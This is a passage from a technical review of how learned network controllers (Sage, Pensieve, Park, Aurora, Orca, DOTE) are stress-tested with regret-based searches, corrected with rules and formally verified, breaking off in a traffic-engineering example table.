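Searches for avoidable failures predate ReGuard. Hè and colleagues describe several earlier searches as looking for low raw reward, but that description does not fit at least two of them. *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) searches for conditions in which a protocol does badly although good performance is feasible. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem of the dead link and scores the gap to a reference, divided by the larger of the two results. On that scale the scenarios above score 44 and 94 per cent. ReGuard adds a reference made from several policies,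 a formal statement about the result, and the correcting rules.

The search changes network conditions rather than altering the controller's inputs directly, as standard attacks on neural networks do. Sage takes 69 inputs that depend on one another, so a direct attack could easily produce a combination that no real link would, such as full utilization and massive queue drops without congestion. If the search sets only bandwidth, loss and delay, the inputs come from the behavior of the emulated network.

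### A search inside a search

The outer level of the search is itself an RL policy. At each step it observes the state of the system and picks the next network conditions within limits that an operator sets, such as a cap on the loss rate or on how quickly capacity can change. At the end of the sequence, it receives the regret as its reward, so over many attempts it learns to build scenarios that the controller handles badly and some reference handles well.

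The inner level finds the best reference. For Sage, ReGuard runs BBR, CUBIC and an older hand-written controller called NewReno through the same sequence and keeps whichever scores highest. Each controller needs its own emulated link, because each builds up a queue that would affect the others if they shared one. ReGuard changes all the links at the same moment and discards any step in which they fall out of sync.

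| Controller | What the search sets | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Bandwidth, loss and delay | Best of BBR, CUBIC and NewReno |
| Pensieve | Bandwidth for each video chunk | Best choices for the next few chunks, with the coming bandwidth known |
| Park | Arrival times and sizes of jobs | Best of three hand-written rules |

These references differ in how strongly they show that a failure was avoidable. BBR is a working program that has no knowledge of the future, so if it does well where Sage fails, the failure was avoidable in practice. Choosing the best of three after the event still involves some hindsight, since an operator would have had to pick one beforehand. Pensieve's reference tries every possible series of choices over a short window while knowing what the bandwidth will be. No real player can do that, so part of Pensieve's regret comes from not knowing the future.

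### What the guarantee covers

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how far the search can fall short. Let *ẽ* be the scenario it returns and *e*\* the true worst case within the operator's limits. Then

$$R(\tilde e) \ge R(e^*) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^*).$$

The error of the outer search, ε, is how far its result falls below the highest score it could have found. The error of the reference, δ(*e*\*), is how far the policy used for comparison falls below the best policy in the true worst case.

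The proof combines three inequalities. The regret that ReGuard measures can't exceed the true regret, because a weaker reference only makes the gap look smaller. The measured regret of *ẽ* is at most ε below the highest measured regret, and so at most ε below the measured regret of *e*\*. The measured regret of *e*\* is at most δ(*e*\*) below its true regret. Together, these show that the true regret of *ẽ* is at most ε + δ(*e*\*) below that of *e*\*.

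If Sage loses 60 per cent in a permitted scenario, its worst case is at least that bad. Anyone can check this by running the scenario again, and the conclusion hardly needs the theorem. An operator who wants to know that nothing worse exists needs a value for ε. Nobody has one, because calculating it would require knowing the maximum that the search was trying to find. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove that any particular RL solver comes close to that maximum. If the search returns a small gap, the controller may be good or the search may be poor, and an operator can't use the theorem to determine which is true.

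The other error term, δ, has a similar difficulty. If "best reference" means the best of BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, the inner step finds it exactly and δ is zero, but the bound then covers only losses relative to those three. If it means the best that any controller could do, δ is unknown too. A condition in which all three heuristics fail would look like an outage, even if a better design could handle it.

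Noise can inflate even the lower bound that a search provides. Two runs of real network software under identical settings give slightly different results, so a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep one inflated by chance. Ahmed and colleagues found that scenarios picked this way scored significantly lower, on average, when tested again. They therefore spend the last tenth of the search time retesting the leading candidates, then measure the winner once more after the search ends. The gap measured in a fresh run is a much safer lower bound than the score that won the search.

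### How large were the gaps?

| Controller | ReGuard | Next best search | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 40.7% (Random) | 1.7% |
| Park | 43.5% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues) | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithm of the gap) | 4.84 | 4.00 (Random) | 1.09 |

These are average gaps over the scenarios that each search found. The abstract by Hè and colleagues gives a loss of 43 to 64 per cent for each of the three controllers, but that range comes from the results for Park and Sage alone. Hè and colleagues report Pensieve's gap only as a logarithm, because long stalls make the raw numbers extremely large.

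The paper also compares the gaps its search found with those found by other searches. For Sage, the gap was 57% larger than the one random sampling found. For Park, it was 6 times the gap found by the search of Gilad and colleagues. For Pensieve, it was 7 times the gap random sampling found, after undoing the logarithm.

Sage's percentages are easier to interpret with its scoring formula. Hè and colleagues give a weight of 0.60 to throughput as a share of capacity and 0.25 to low delay, and subtract a penalty for packet loss with a weight of 0.15. If BBR fills the link and Sage gets 94 per cent less throughput, with little delay or packet loss for either, BBR scores 0.85 and Sage 0.286, which is 66 per cent lower. A sender that transmitted almost nothing would still score 0.25 for low delay, so its score would be at most about 71 per cent lower than BBR's. In its worst scenario, Sage did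 70 per cent worse. If the percentages refer to this score, as seems likely, the search had found nearly the largest drop that excessive caution can cause, though a sender that floods the link can do worse.

Park's percentages measure extra completion time, so they can exceed 100. In its worst scenario the gap was 204 per cent, meaning completion took about three times as long as under the reference.

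### Why random sampling did so well

Random sampling came second for two of the three controllers, ahead of every guided search except ReGuard. This fits poorly with the argument by Hè and colleagues that random scenarios rarely reveal differences between policies. For Sage, random scenarios showed an average gap of 41 per cent, so a tester with a simple random generator would have found the problem.

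The other searches had different aims, which probably explains much of why they did poorly. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) looks for conditions that are useful for training. It measures how far the learned policy falls behind one hand-written baseline and decides where to look next using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far. It then adds the conditions with the largest gaps to the training set and repeats. If the baseline also does badly, the search finds no gap and moves on, even where the policy could improve a great deal. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a baseline made from several heuristics reduces it.

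*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that trains a failure predictor on the agent's earlier episodes, as Uesato and colleagues did. Indago then alters the settings that most affect the prediction and runs the agent only on those it predicts are most likely to cause failure. On a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50 per cent more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. But Indago predicts whether an agent will fail, whereas ReGuard's comparison measures the size of the gap. Indago also stays within the range of conditions that the agent met in training, while Random drew from the whole permitted range. I suspect that most of Random's success came from the extremes of that range.

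*DreamTest* (2026), which extends Indago's approach, warns that a search that starts from recorded failures may merely replay them, and that a record from early training may describe a failure that the finished agent no longer makes. It therefore reruns every scenario with the finished agent and counts only new failures. ReGuard's failure counts need similar caution because many of its scenarios expose the same flaw, so a hundred bad scenarios for Sage may reflect only one or two underlying problems.

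The ranking also depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Hè and colleagues adjusted the gaps for the scale of each scenario. On that measure, the scenarios from Xia and colleagues' method were about as hard for Sage as ReGuard's, with gaps of 0.302 and 0.288 respectively.

### Idle servers and nearly dead links

Park's failure is the clearest of the three. Park distributes jobs among ten servers of different speeds, using an estimate of the load on each server and the size of the new job. In ReGuard's scenarios it sent 76 per cent of all jobs to server 1, one of the slowest, compared with 6 per cent on ordinary workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the decisions. A hand-written rule that sends each job to the server that will finish it soonest used the fast servers for most of the same jobs. The cluster had plenty of capacity, so the failure came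 from how Park assigned jobs, a flaw that had mostly not shown up on ordinary workloads.

Hè and colleagues trace this failure to short bursts of large jobs that interrupt a stream of small ones. In one stretch of 107 decisions, Park sent 97 per cent of the smallest jobs to slow servers. The mix of requests to a real service could plausibly change this suddenly, so an operator would want to know about the failure before deployment.

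Pensieve's failure is harder to judge. When bandwidth dropped and stayed low, it kept requesting chunks that the link couldn't deliver in time. In 21 per cent of decisions it chose a higher bitrate than the reference, requesting 1,073 kbps on average where the reference requested 309. This is a flaw that would cause long stalls on a slow but usable link.

But the largest mismatch occurred on a link of 0.001 Mbps, where Pensieve chose the sharpest version and the reference chose the smallest. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes 17,200 seconds, or almost five hours, to arrive in the sharpest version and 20 minutes in the smallest. No viewer would wait for either, so in practice this is an outage in which every policy fails. Regret was meant to filter out such cases, but this one passes because Pensieve's reward subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, without limit. The extra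 16,000 seconds produce a regret of about 68,800 points from a single decision. The base-ten logarithm of that is 4.84, the same as the average gap reported for Pensieve. The match may be a coincidence, but one choice on a link this slow is enough to produce a gap of the reported size.

Such a link is also far below the 0.2 Mbps minimum in Pensieve's original traces. An operator could fix the measurement by setting a minimum bandwidth for the search, or by capping the stall penalty at the point when a viewer would have left. A cap of a few minutes would almost eliminate the regret in this example. I would therefore put much more weight on the Sage and Park results than on the enormous increase in Pensieve's regret over ordinary traces.

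### Are hand-written controllers any safer?

ReGuard searches for scenarios in which at least one of three hand-written controllers outperforms Sage, a learned controller. To do well in this test, Sage would have to match the best of the three in every scenario. This is a sensible way to find Sage's weaknesses, but it can't show that BBR has fewer, because nobody searched for scenarios in which BBR fails and Sage succeeds.

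Searches aimed at hand-written controllers find many failures. Ahmed and colleagues tested 17 congestion controllers from the Linux kernel against one another. In 448 of 544 comparisons, they found conditions that put the target controller at a disadvantage. In another test, they found a scenario in which BBR's throughput was 79 per cent below what the link could carry. They traced some failures to previously unnoticed kernel bugs.

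Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, compared learned and hand-written controllers more directly. They trained an RL adversary against each of six controllers in turn to vary a link's bandwidth, within limits on how abruptly it could change. The two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, lost 12 and 7 per cent of their bandwidth utilization, and the four hand-written ones lost between 17 and 30 per cent. The learned controllers adjusted more precisely when bandwidth changed, while fixed rules limited the others.

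These results are compatible with ReGuard's, because Chen and colleagues measured how far each controller fell below its own ordinary performance, in a test where the adversary controlled only bandwidth. Orca may also be more robust than Sage because it adjusts a conventional controller only from time to time and leaves the fine-grained control to it. Together, the experiments suggest that both kinds of controller have serious weaknesses, and that an operator who replaces one kind with the other mostly takes on unfamiliar weaknesses in place of known ones.

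### Turning failures into rules

Each scenario ReGuard finds comes with a record of what a better policy did under the same conditions. Hè and colleagues use these records to correct the controller without retraining it. ReGuard compares the two policies' actions in states from high-regret scenarios and gives each state one of three labels. The label is "back off" if the controller was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, and "abstain" if the evidence is unclear or the controller was doing well enough.

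A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict the label. It expresses them as percentiles of the values seen on ordinary traces. Under one rule for Sage, the sender should, in effect, send faster if loss is in the top 5 per cent of its usual values, delay in the lowest quarter and the recent delivery rate in the lowest tenth. One rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 750 kbps when the buffer is low, recent downloads were slow and the next chunk is large.

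While the controller runs, ReGuard checks its current observation against the rules. If no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the controller's action unchanged. If one does, ReGuard moves Sage's action by a small fixed step. For Pensieve and Park, it takes the action that the controller rates highest from a set of safe choices. The checks are fast enough for all three controllers. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision and uses about half of that with the rules, compared with 41 per cent without them.

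With the first set of rules, the gap on ReGuard's own scenarios fell by 85 per cent for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park. Park's figure is uncertain. It fits a starting gap of 43.5 per cent, but the paper elsewhere gives 33.5 per cent, and the numbers in the earlier version by Hè and colleagues work out to a reduction of 73 per cent. Pensieve was still failing badly after its 85 per cent reduction, with an adjusted gap of 94.8, against 0.57 on ordinary traces.

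The rules also helped in scenarios from other searches. They removed 90 per cent of Sage's gap in the scenarios of Gilad and colleagues and 75 per cent of Pensieve's gap in random scenarios. They helped less in Indago's scenarios, where they removed 22 per cent of the gap for Pensieve and 36 per cent for Park. On ordinary traces, they reduced the already small gaps by 19 to 36 per cent. This matters because operators would probably soon switch off a safeguard that hurt everyday performance.

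Retraining did much worse for Sage on ordinary traces, where it raised the adjusted gap from 0.009 to between 0.08 and 0.15. But further training protected Park better than the rules did in the scenarios of Gilad and colleagues. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on adversarial traces and raised its utilization under attack from 85 to 92 per cent, with less than a 1 per cent change on normal traffic. Whether retraining damages ordinary performance seems to depend on the controller and the method.

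### Searching again

After learning a set of rules, ReGuard searches for new failures in the protected controller, adds them to its records and learns a new set of rules from everything collected so far. Over three rounds, the average gap it could find fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent for Sage and from 33.5 to 2.4 per cent for Park. For Pensieve, the gap fell to about 1.4 times its gap on ordinary traces.

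Hè and colleagues conclude that the worst-case gap itself has shrunk. That is probably true, but they measured only the gaps that the search found, and Park's results give a reason to doubt that it found the worst. With the first rules in place, the original scenarios still gave Park an average gap of 9.1 per cent, according to the earlier version by Hè and colleagues. A new search against the protected Park found scenarios with an average gap of only 6.2 per cent. If both figures refer to the same rules, the new search did worse than replaying the old scenarios, so its error ε was well above zero. A tester who wants to rely on the later rounds should at least replay every earlier scenario and try a different search method.

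The rules have a more worrying gap when several senders share a link. Hè and colleagues left fairness between senders to future work, so ReGuard's score for Sage measures only one sender's performance. The rule that makes Sage send faster when loss is high, delay is low and little is getting through is sensible on a link with random loss. But the same readings can occur when many senders crowd onto a link with a very short queue. Packets are lost because the link is full, delay stays low because the queue is short, and each sender gets only a small share. If every copy of Sage then sends faster, losses rise, the rule keeps firing and the link receives more and more packets that it has to drop.

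Nobody has reported this happening with ReGuard, and Sage's own policy might restrain it. But the rules come from comparisons with hand-written controllers, including BBR. Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which a newer version of BBR left a competing CUBIC sender with less than a tenth of BBR's throughput. Senders are likely to crowd together in this way during a regional emergency, when many people try to use whatever links remain. To test for it, ReGuard would have to run many protected senders on one link and score the total they deliver.

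## Congestion control: proving how a policy acts over whole ranges of inputs

A search such as ReGuard can show that a controller fails, but it can't prove that no failures exist. Formal verification can provide such a proof for a narrower question. A verification program takes a trained neural network, a range for each input and a property that the output should have, then tries to determine whether the property holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges. There are infinitely many combinations, so the program analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on examples.

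Congestion controllers are good candidates because their networks are small and some of their duties are easy to state. For instance, a sender shouldn't cut its rate if delay is low and the link is losing no packets. For each of the ten intervals in Aurora's observation, write $g_i$ for the change in delay, $r_i$ for the delay divided by the lowest so far, and $s_i$ for the packets sent per packet acknowledged. The property is then

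$$\pi(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } |g_i| \le 0.01,\ \ 1 \le r_i \le 1.05,\ \ s_i = 1 \quad (i = 1, \dots, 10),$$

where π(*x*) is Aurora's output, which cuts the rate when it is negative. The limits of 0.01 and 1.05 are only examples. Someone who knows networks has to decide what counts as low delay.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input within the ranges that makes π(*x*) negative. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the fault by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

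### Bounding a two-neuron network

The simplest way to cover a whole range is to push its two ends through the network. Take a network with a single input *d*, a measure of delay that is zero when the queue is empty, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 + 2d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 4d - 1), \qquad a = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose *a* should not be negative for any delay *d* from 0 to 0.4. Over that range, 1 + 2*d* runs from 1 to 1.8, and so does $h_1$. The sum 4*d* − 1 runs from −1 to 0.6, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.6. The output can't be lower than the smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This proves that *a* is not negative for any delay in the range.

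| Range of *d* | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on *a* | True range of *a* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 1 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 1 to 1.5 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.6 | 1 to 2.2 | 0 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | Undecided |
| 0 to 1.2 | 1 to 3.4 | 0 to 3.8 | −2.8 to 3.4 | −0.4 to 1.5 | Undecided |

In the second row the property is true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. An output of −0.4 would require both $h_1$ = 1, which happens only at *d* = 0, and $h_2$ = 1.4, which happens only at *d* = 0.6. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two units as if they could have different inputs. In the third row the property is false, since *a* = −0.4 at *d* = 1.2, but the method gives the same result.

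Splitting the range tightens the bounds. For *d* from 0 to 0.3, the output lies between 0.8 and 1.6, and for *d* from 0.3 to 0.6, it lies between 0.2 and 2. Two pieces are therefore enough to prove the property for the second row. In the third row, the piece from 1.15 to 1.2 gives bounds of −0.5 to −0.2, so every delay in that piece breaks the property.

Interval bounds are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but incomplete, meaning that they can fail to determine whether a property holds. A complete verifier eventually determines this in every case by considering each ReLU in its two states, passing its input through or returning zero. Once the states are fixed, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check. However, the smallest networks in the study by Amir and colleagues have 48 hidden units, which gives 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 280 trillion, combinations of states.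 Verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Aurora and the trouble with knowing the right answer

In 2021 Eliyahu, Kazak, Katz and Schapira introduced whiRL, a tool that applies a general-purpose verifier named Marabou to learned network controllers. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, give the example of using it to check whether Pensieve can still choose the sharpest version when the buffer holds at most one chunk and recent throughput has been at some very low value. They call this a point property because the user picks a particular network state and the verifier checks the policy there or close by.

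Aurora originally used tanh units, which are curved, but many verifiers handle only units made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Verification studies therefore use versions of Aurora with ReLU units, and their proofs apply only to those versions. The original may differ from them most on extreme inputs, where tanh levels off and ReLU doesn't.

Point properties work best in extreme states because the right action is obvious there. In most other states, nobody can say exactly how much a sender should speed up or slow down. Amir and colleagues, whose 16 Aurora agents behaved very differently from one another after a sudden loss of bandwidth, found a way to use a verifier without specifying the right action. They assumed that there are many ways to decide badly but few to decide well, so independently trained agents that all decide well should make similar decisions.

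For each of the 120 pairs among the sixteen agents, they joined the two networks into one with shared inputs and used Marabou to check whether any input in the chosen range could make the outputs differ by at least α. If one could, they raised α, and if not, they lowered it, halving the remaining interval each time until they found the largest possible disagreement. An agent's disagreement score is the average of its largest possible disagreements with each of the other agents. The researchers discarded the quarter of the agents with the highest scores, recalculated the scores among the rest and repeated the process.

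Luck is a poor explanation for the procedure's results. It first removed the four agents that performed worst in simulation on the link with little room for queueing, and a random choice of four had a 1 in 1,820 chance of picking them. By the end, it had removed all nine failing agents and four of the seven that coped, and the best performer was among the three left. It also removed every failing agent from a second set of Aurora agents with longer training, and from sets of agents trained on three unrelated tasks.

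In a longer version of the study, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that need less computation would do as well. They replaced the verifier with a gradient method, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that increases the disagreement. This method found the same maximum as the verifier for 104 of the 120 Aurora pairs, and a failing agent survived under only one of the three rules they tried for discarding agents. Random sampling with 1,000 inputs also failed to remove failing agents in some cases. The verifier's exact answers helped, but by less than the computing time they required might suggest. The Aurora tests took 24,000 queries, each with a limit of 12 hours, and 12 of them ran out of time.

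The outcome is a ranking, and Amir and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee the selected agents are correct. Agents trained in the same simulator can make the same mistake. Aurora's simulator lacked the processing noise that disrupted the policy on a 1-millisecond link, and 16 copies might all respond to that noise with the same error and so agree perfectly.

Agents that coped in simulation could also disagree widely. Among the discarded agents that had coped, the largest disagreement within a pair averaged 20.7, compared with 26.2 among those that had failed. On Aurora's original scale, an output of 0 holds the rate steady and an output of 20.7 raises it by half in a single interval, and it is hard to see how both could be right for the same input. Evidently, an agent could do well in simulation and still make bad decisions somewhere in the range, though perhaps on inputs that seldom or never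 occur.

### Putting the verifier into training

A developer who selects among finished agents can choose only from what training produced. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) instead made the verifier part of training in *C3*. They later published the system as Canopy, the controller that lost less bandwidth than Orca in the attacks by Chen and colleagues. The results here are from the 2024 version.

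They started from Orca, which makes occasional adjustments to CUBIC. Orca's neural network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies CUBIC's congestion window by 2<sup>2*a*</sup>, so it can change the window to anything from a quarter of its size to four times its size.

Yang and colleagues ran Orca on a link with changing bandwidth, where it performed reasonably well. They then added random noise of at most 5 per cent to its measurements of queueing delay. Real measurements contain similar errors, for instance because receivers delay some acknowledgements. With the noise, Orca kept its window small even when the measured delay was low, and left much of the link unused. On another trace, with no added noise, CUBIC computed windows of more than 100 packets to fill an almost empty link, but Orca kept cutting them to fewer than 50.

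The researchers wrote two properties to rule out such behaviour. Let $q$ be the queueing delay, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $W_i$ the window at step *i*. The first property concerns performance:

$$\text{all recent } q \ge 0.75 \ \Rightarrow\ W_i \le W_{i-1}, \qquad \text{all recent } q \le 0.25 \ \Rightarrow\ W_i \ge W_{i-1}.$$

The second property is robustness. If noise changes the observed delay by up to 5 per cent, the congestion window must change by no more than 1 per cent.

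During training, the verifier uses interval bounds to calculate the range of windows that the network could choose, and the network earns a reward equal to the share of that range which the property allows. In the second row of the toy example, the bounds run from −0.4 to 2.2 and the property allows everything from 0 up, so the reward would be 2.2/2.6, or 0.85. A simple pass or fail would give training little to work with, because a network that isn't yet close to satisfying the property would fail however it changed. The total reward is

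$$(1 - \lambda) \times \text{Orca's ordinary reward} + \lambda \times \text{verifier's reward},$$

with λ = 0.25 in the version that worked best.

Training raised the share of certified decisions, but many remained uncertified. At each step of a test, Yang and colleagues split the range of delays into 50 pieces and tried to certify each one. Every piece passed in 50 to 66 per cent of steps for the high-delay half of the first property, and in 62 to 71 per cent for the low-delay half. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. For robustness, the new controller passed in 44 to 70 per cent of steps and Orca in fewer than 5 per cent.

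A step that didn't pass may not be a violation, since the bounds may have been too loose. A step that did pass is certified only for a range of delays, with throughput, loss and the other inputs fixed at the values the controller observed at that moment. The certificates therefore cover conditions close to those in the 22 test traces. If a storm produced a combination of loss and throughput that no trace contained, no certificate would apply to it.

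Under the same 5 per cent noise, Orca's measured use of the available bandwidth dropped by up to 18 per cent, compared with at most 2 per cent for the version trained for robustness. The version trained for performance had 95th-percentile delays 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's on links with large buffers and 7 to 38 per cent lower on links with small buffers, where it also lost fewer packets.

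However, it used 7.5 per cent less of the available bandwidth than Orca on real traces with large buffers, because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Raising λ to 0.5 or 0.75 cut delay further but lowered bandwidth use by another 8 to 10 per cent. Training also ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed.

Ordinary training raised Orca's reward but lowered the verifier's score for the performance property. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have seen steady improvement and missed that the policy was moving away from a rule most network engineers would take for granted.

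### Comparing a policy with itself

Zangooei and colleagues check such rules over whole ranges of states, without fixing any of the inputs at observed values. Their tool, diffRL, makes two copies of one policy, gives the first an input *x* and the second a slightly different input *x* + *s*, and checks how far the two actions can differ. In their terms, it tests a symbolic property:

$$f\big(\pi(x),\ \pi(x+s)\big) \le d \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the range and every permitted change } s.$$

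For robustness, *s* may change every input a little, and *f* is the size of the difference between the two actions. For monotonicity, *s* changes an input in one direction only, and *f* measures how far the action moves in the wrong direction. For example, a video player shouldn't choose a much lower bitrate because throughput has gone up. Nobody has to specify the right bitrate to test this, because the property only describes how two choices should relate.

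Pensieve picks the bitrate its network scores highest, which is hard for a verifier to handle when the input can be anything in a range. The tool therefore splits each property into separate questions about pairs of actions. Pensieve has six bitrates, and Zangooei and colleagues counted a drop of three or more levels as a violation. Six pairs of bitrates are that far apart, so monotonicity in throughput became six questions. The researchers gave each one to two solvers, with a ten-minute limit.

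The solvers answered most questions about Pensieve when each input was restricted to the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but timed out on many more over the full range. A version of Pensieve with 27,142 parameters earned almost the same reward as one with 103,174, and the solvers left about 45 per cent fewer questions about it unanswered. The choice of solver also mattered, because about 60 per cent of the questions answered for the larger version were solved by only one solver. Some properties that held at one stage of training failed after more training, so an operator who retrains a policy has to repeat the proofs.

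The most dramatic counterexample came from CMARS, a learned controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In one state it gave a group 3 of 30 units, and a change of 0.001 in its inputs, which run from 0 to 1, raised this to 29. There was little traffic at the time, so the mistake might have done little harm. In another version with 15 units, a similarly small change cut a group's share from 9 units to 1 while queues were about half full and some users were already getting worse service than promised, which could do real harm. Monitoring that logged only averages would probably miss both cases.

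The researchers tested two monotonicity properties and one robustness property on a version of Aurora with nine inputs. All three properties held when each input was restricted to 70 per cent of its range, which covers only 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or about 4 per cent, of the possible input combinations. All three failed over the full range. Only one of the three solvers the researchers used finished the full-range checks.

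A combination is excluded if at least one input is near an end of its range, and severe events tend to produce such inputs. Ordinary conditions may be excluded too. For example, if the share of packets acknowledged can range from 0 to 1, the middle 70 per cent leaves out a link that delivers every packet.

The violations may have been minor. A violation was counted when the policy's average output went from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. With Aurora's original step size, this can mean that the policy cut the sending rate by 0.6 per cent when it should have raised it by the same amount. Such a reversal matters only if it persists, and checking a single decision can't show whether it does.

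### From one action to a whole episode

All these checks concern a single decision, while an operator mostly cares about the total over an episode. Hè and colleagues consider a proof about the whole closed loop intractable in practice. To prove a minimum throughput for Sage, a verifier would need to describe exactly, over hundreds of round trips, the neural network, how Linux spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements, the queue and the changing link. They add that whiRL works within simplified models and that Canopy depends on rules specific to congestion control.

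The objection about specific rules is the weaker one. Yang and colleagues argue that their training method would work with other controllers and properties, though they tried it only on Orca. Zangooei and colleagues applied the same two kinds of property to three different tasks and needed only modest networking knowledge to do so.

The two sides disagree less about the closed loop than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that proving a property of a sequence of actions requires a model of the environment, which usually rests on strong assumptions. In the case Zangooei and colleagues present for one-step proofs, such a proof covers every observation in the range, whatever happened earlier, including histories that never occur in practice. If no observation in the range leads to a bad action, then none that the network actually receives within that range can.

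This argument is correct, and it implies that every action in a long episode has the property as long as the observations stay within the range. Under the property at the start of this section, Aurora's rate would never fall while delay stayed low and the link lost no packets. Under a stronger property, that the output is at least 1 everywhere in the range, the rate would keep rising as long as the observations stayed there.

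But the proof can't establish that the observations will stay in the range, and the controller's own actions may push them out. As the controller raises its sending rate, the queue fills, the delay rises above the limit and the proof no longer applies. A severe event may push the observations out of the range before the controller has done anything.

A policy can satisfy the property at every step and still perform badly over a whole episode. For example, a policy that always outputs 0 satisfies it because it never cuts the rate. If a link recovered from 5 to 150 Mbps, a sender with this policy would stay at 5 Mbps and leave 97 per cent of the capacity idle. Zangooei and colleagues point out that any constant policy is perfectly monotonic and robust too. The property also wouldn't have prevented Sage's collapse on the fast link with occasional losses, because it applies only when there are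 no losses.

Permitted errors can also build up. The robustness property allows noise to change Orca's window by up to 1 per cent at each step. If each window builds on the last and the errors all go the same way, the window is off by a factor of two after 70 steps. Long before that, the delays observed with and without noise will probably differ by more than 5 per cent, and the property will no longer limit the difference between the two runs.

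A counterexample doesn't prove that an episode would go badly. It may combine inputs in a way that no real network could produce. Hè and colleagues raise the same objection to attacking Sage's 69 inputs directly. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the ranges to exclude such cases, but someone has to judge each time whether a strange state is impossible or merely rare. Even if the state can occur, the controller may correct its mistake one interval later. A tester can find out by recreating the state in an emulator and letting the controller run from there.

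Verifiers can extend a proof over several steps by chaining copies of the policy, one per step, and using equations to model how the network link behaves between steps. Ten steps of a policy with 48 ReLU units involve 480 units, and the proof holds only for links that obey the equations.

A more modest use of a one-step proof avoids these problems. The proof's range is explicit, so a runtime monitor can check in every interval whether the current observation lies within it, and hand over to a conventional controller when it doesn't. The learned policy then never acts outside the conditions that the proof covers. With ranges as narrow as those in the Aurora tests, however, the conventional controller might be in control most of the time.

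## Traffic routing: demand surges and broken links outside the training data

Aurora and Sage decide how fast one computer sends data, while the operator of a large network must decide which links all the traffic should use. Cloud companies such as Microsoft run wide-area networks (WANs) that connect data centers across continents, usually with several paths between each pair of sites. In traffic engineering, the operator chooses what share of each pair's traffic takes each path and revises those shares every few minutes.

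The main input is a demand table, which lists how much traffic each site wants to send to every other. Write $D_{st}$ for the demand from site *s* to site *t*, $P_{st}$ for the available paths between them, $x_p$ for the share of that demand sent along path *p*, and $c_e$ for the capacity of link *e*. The utilization of the link is then

$$u_e = \frac{1}{c_e}\sum_{s,t}\ \sum_{p \in P_{st},\ e \in p} D_{st}\,x_p .$$

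A common goal is to minimize the largest $u_e$ in the network, which leaves room for failures and spikes. If operators knew the demands in advance, a standard solver could find the best shares exactly, because the problem is a linear program. But they have to set the shares before the traffic arrives, so the conventional approach is to predict the next demand table and optimize for the prediction.

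### DOTE: from recent demands straight to shares

*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOTE, a learned controller that does not predict demand first. Its neural network takes the last 12 demand tables and outputs the shares for the next interval. In training, it does this for thousands of past intervals. Each time, a program calculates how heavily those shares would have loaded the busiest link and adjusts the neural network's weights to reduce that load. The formula for utilization is known, so training can follow its slope instead of relying on trial and error. An RL system did far worse in the researchers' tests.

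An example adapted from the paper shows why skipping the prediction can help. Sites A and B both send traffic to site D. Each has a direct link to D and can also send through site C, which has a single link to D. Every link can carry 6 units. Half the time A sends 10 units and B sends 5, and the rest of the time the amounts are swapped. A predictor that minimizes its average error predicts 7.5 units from each site, and the best plan for that prediction sends two-thirds of each site's traffic directly. The site that sends 10 units then puts 6.67 on its direct link, 11 per cent over capacity. Sending 60 per cent directly avoids overload in both cases, and DOTE learns this split from past demands.

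The 60 per cent rule works because A and B never peak together. If both sent 10 units at once, the link from C would receive 8 units, 33 per cent more than it can carry. The two-thirds plan would overload the links into D by only 11 per cent, the smallest overload possible with that much traffic.

On real demands from two research networks and Microsoft's WAN, DOTE performed nearly as well as an oracle that knew the next demand table. It was up to 25 per cent better than the other schemes at the median and up to 170 per cent better at the 99th percentile. Perry and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training converges to the best possible mapping from recent demands to shares. The proof assumes that any sequence of recent demand tables is as likely in operation as it was in training. They call this assumption fundamental to any data-driven approach,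 but a regional emergency clearly violates it.

### A good split on the wrong day

Suppose a site sends 8 units of traffic over a north path and a south path, each with a capacity of 10. Other traffic usually uses 6 units on the south path, so training has led the controller to send 80 per cent of the site's traffic north.

| Conditions | North path | South path | Busiest path under the best split |
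|---|---|---|---|
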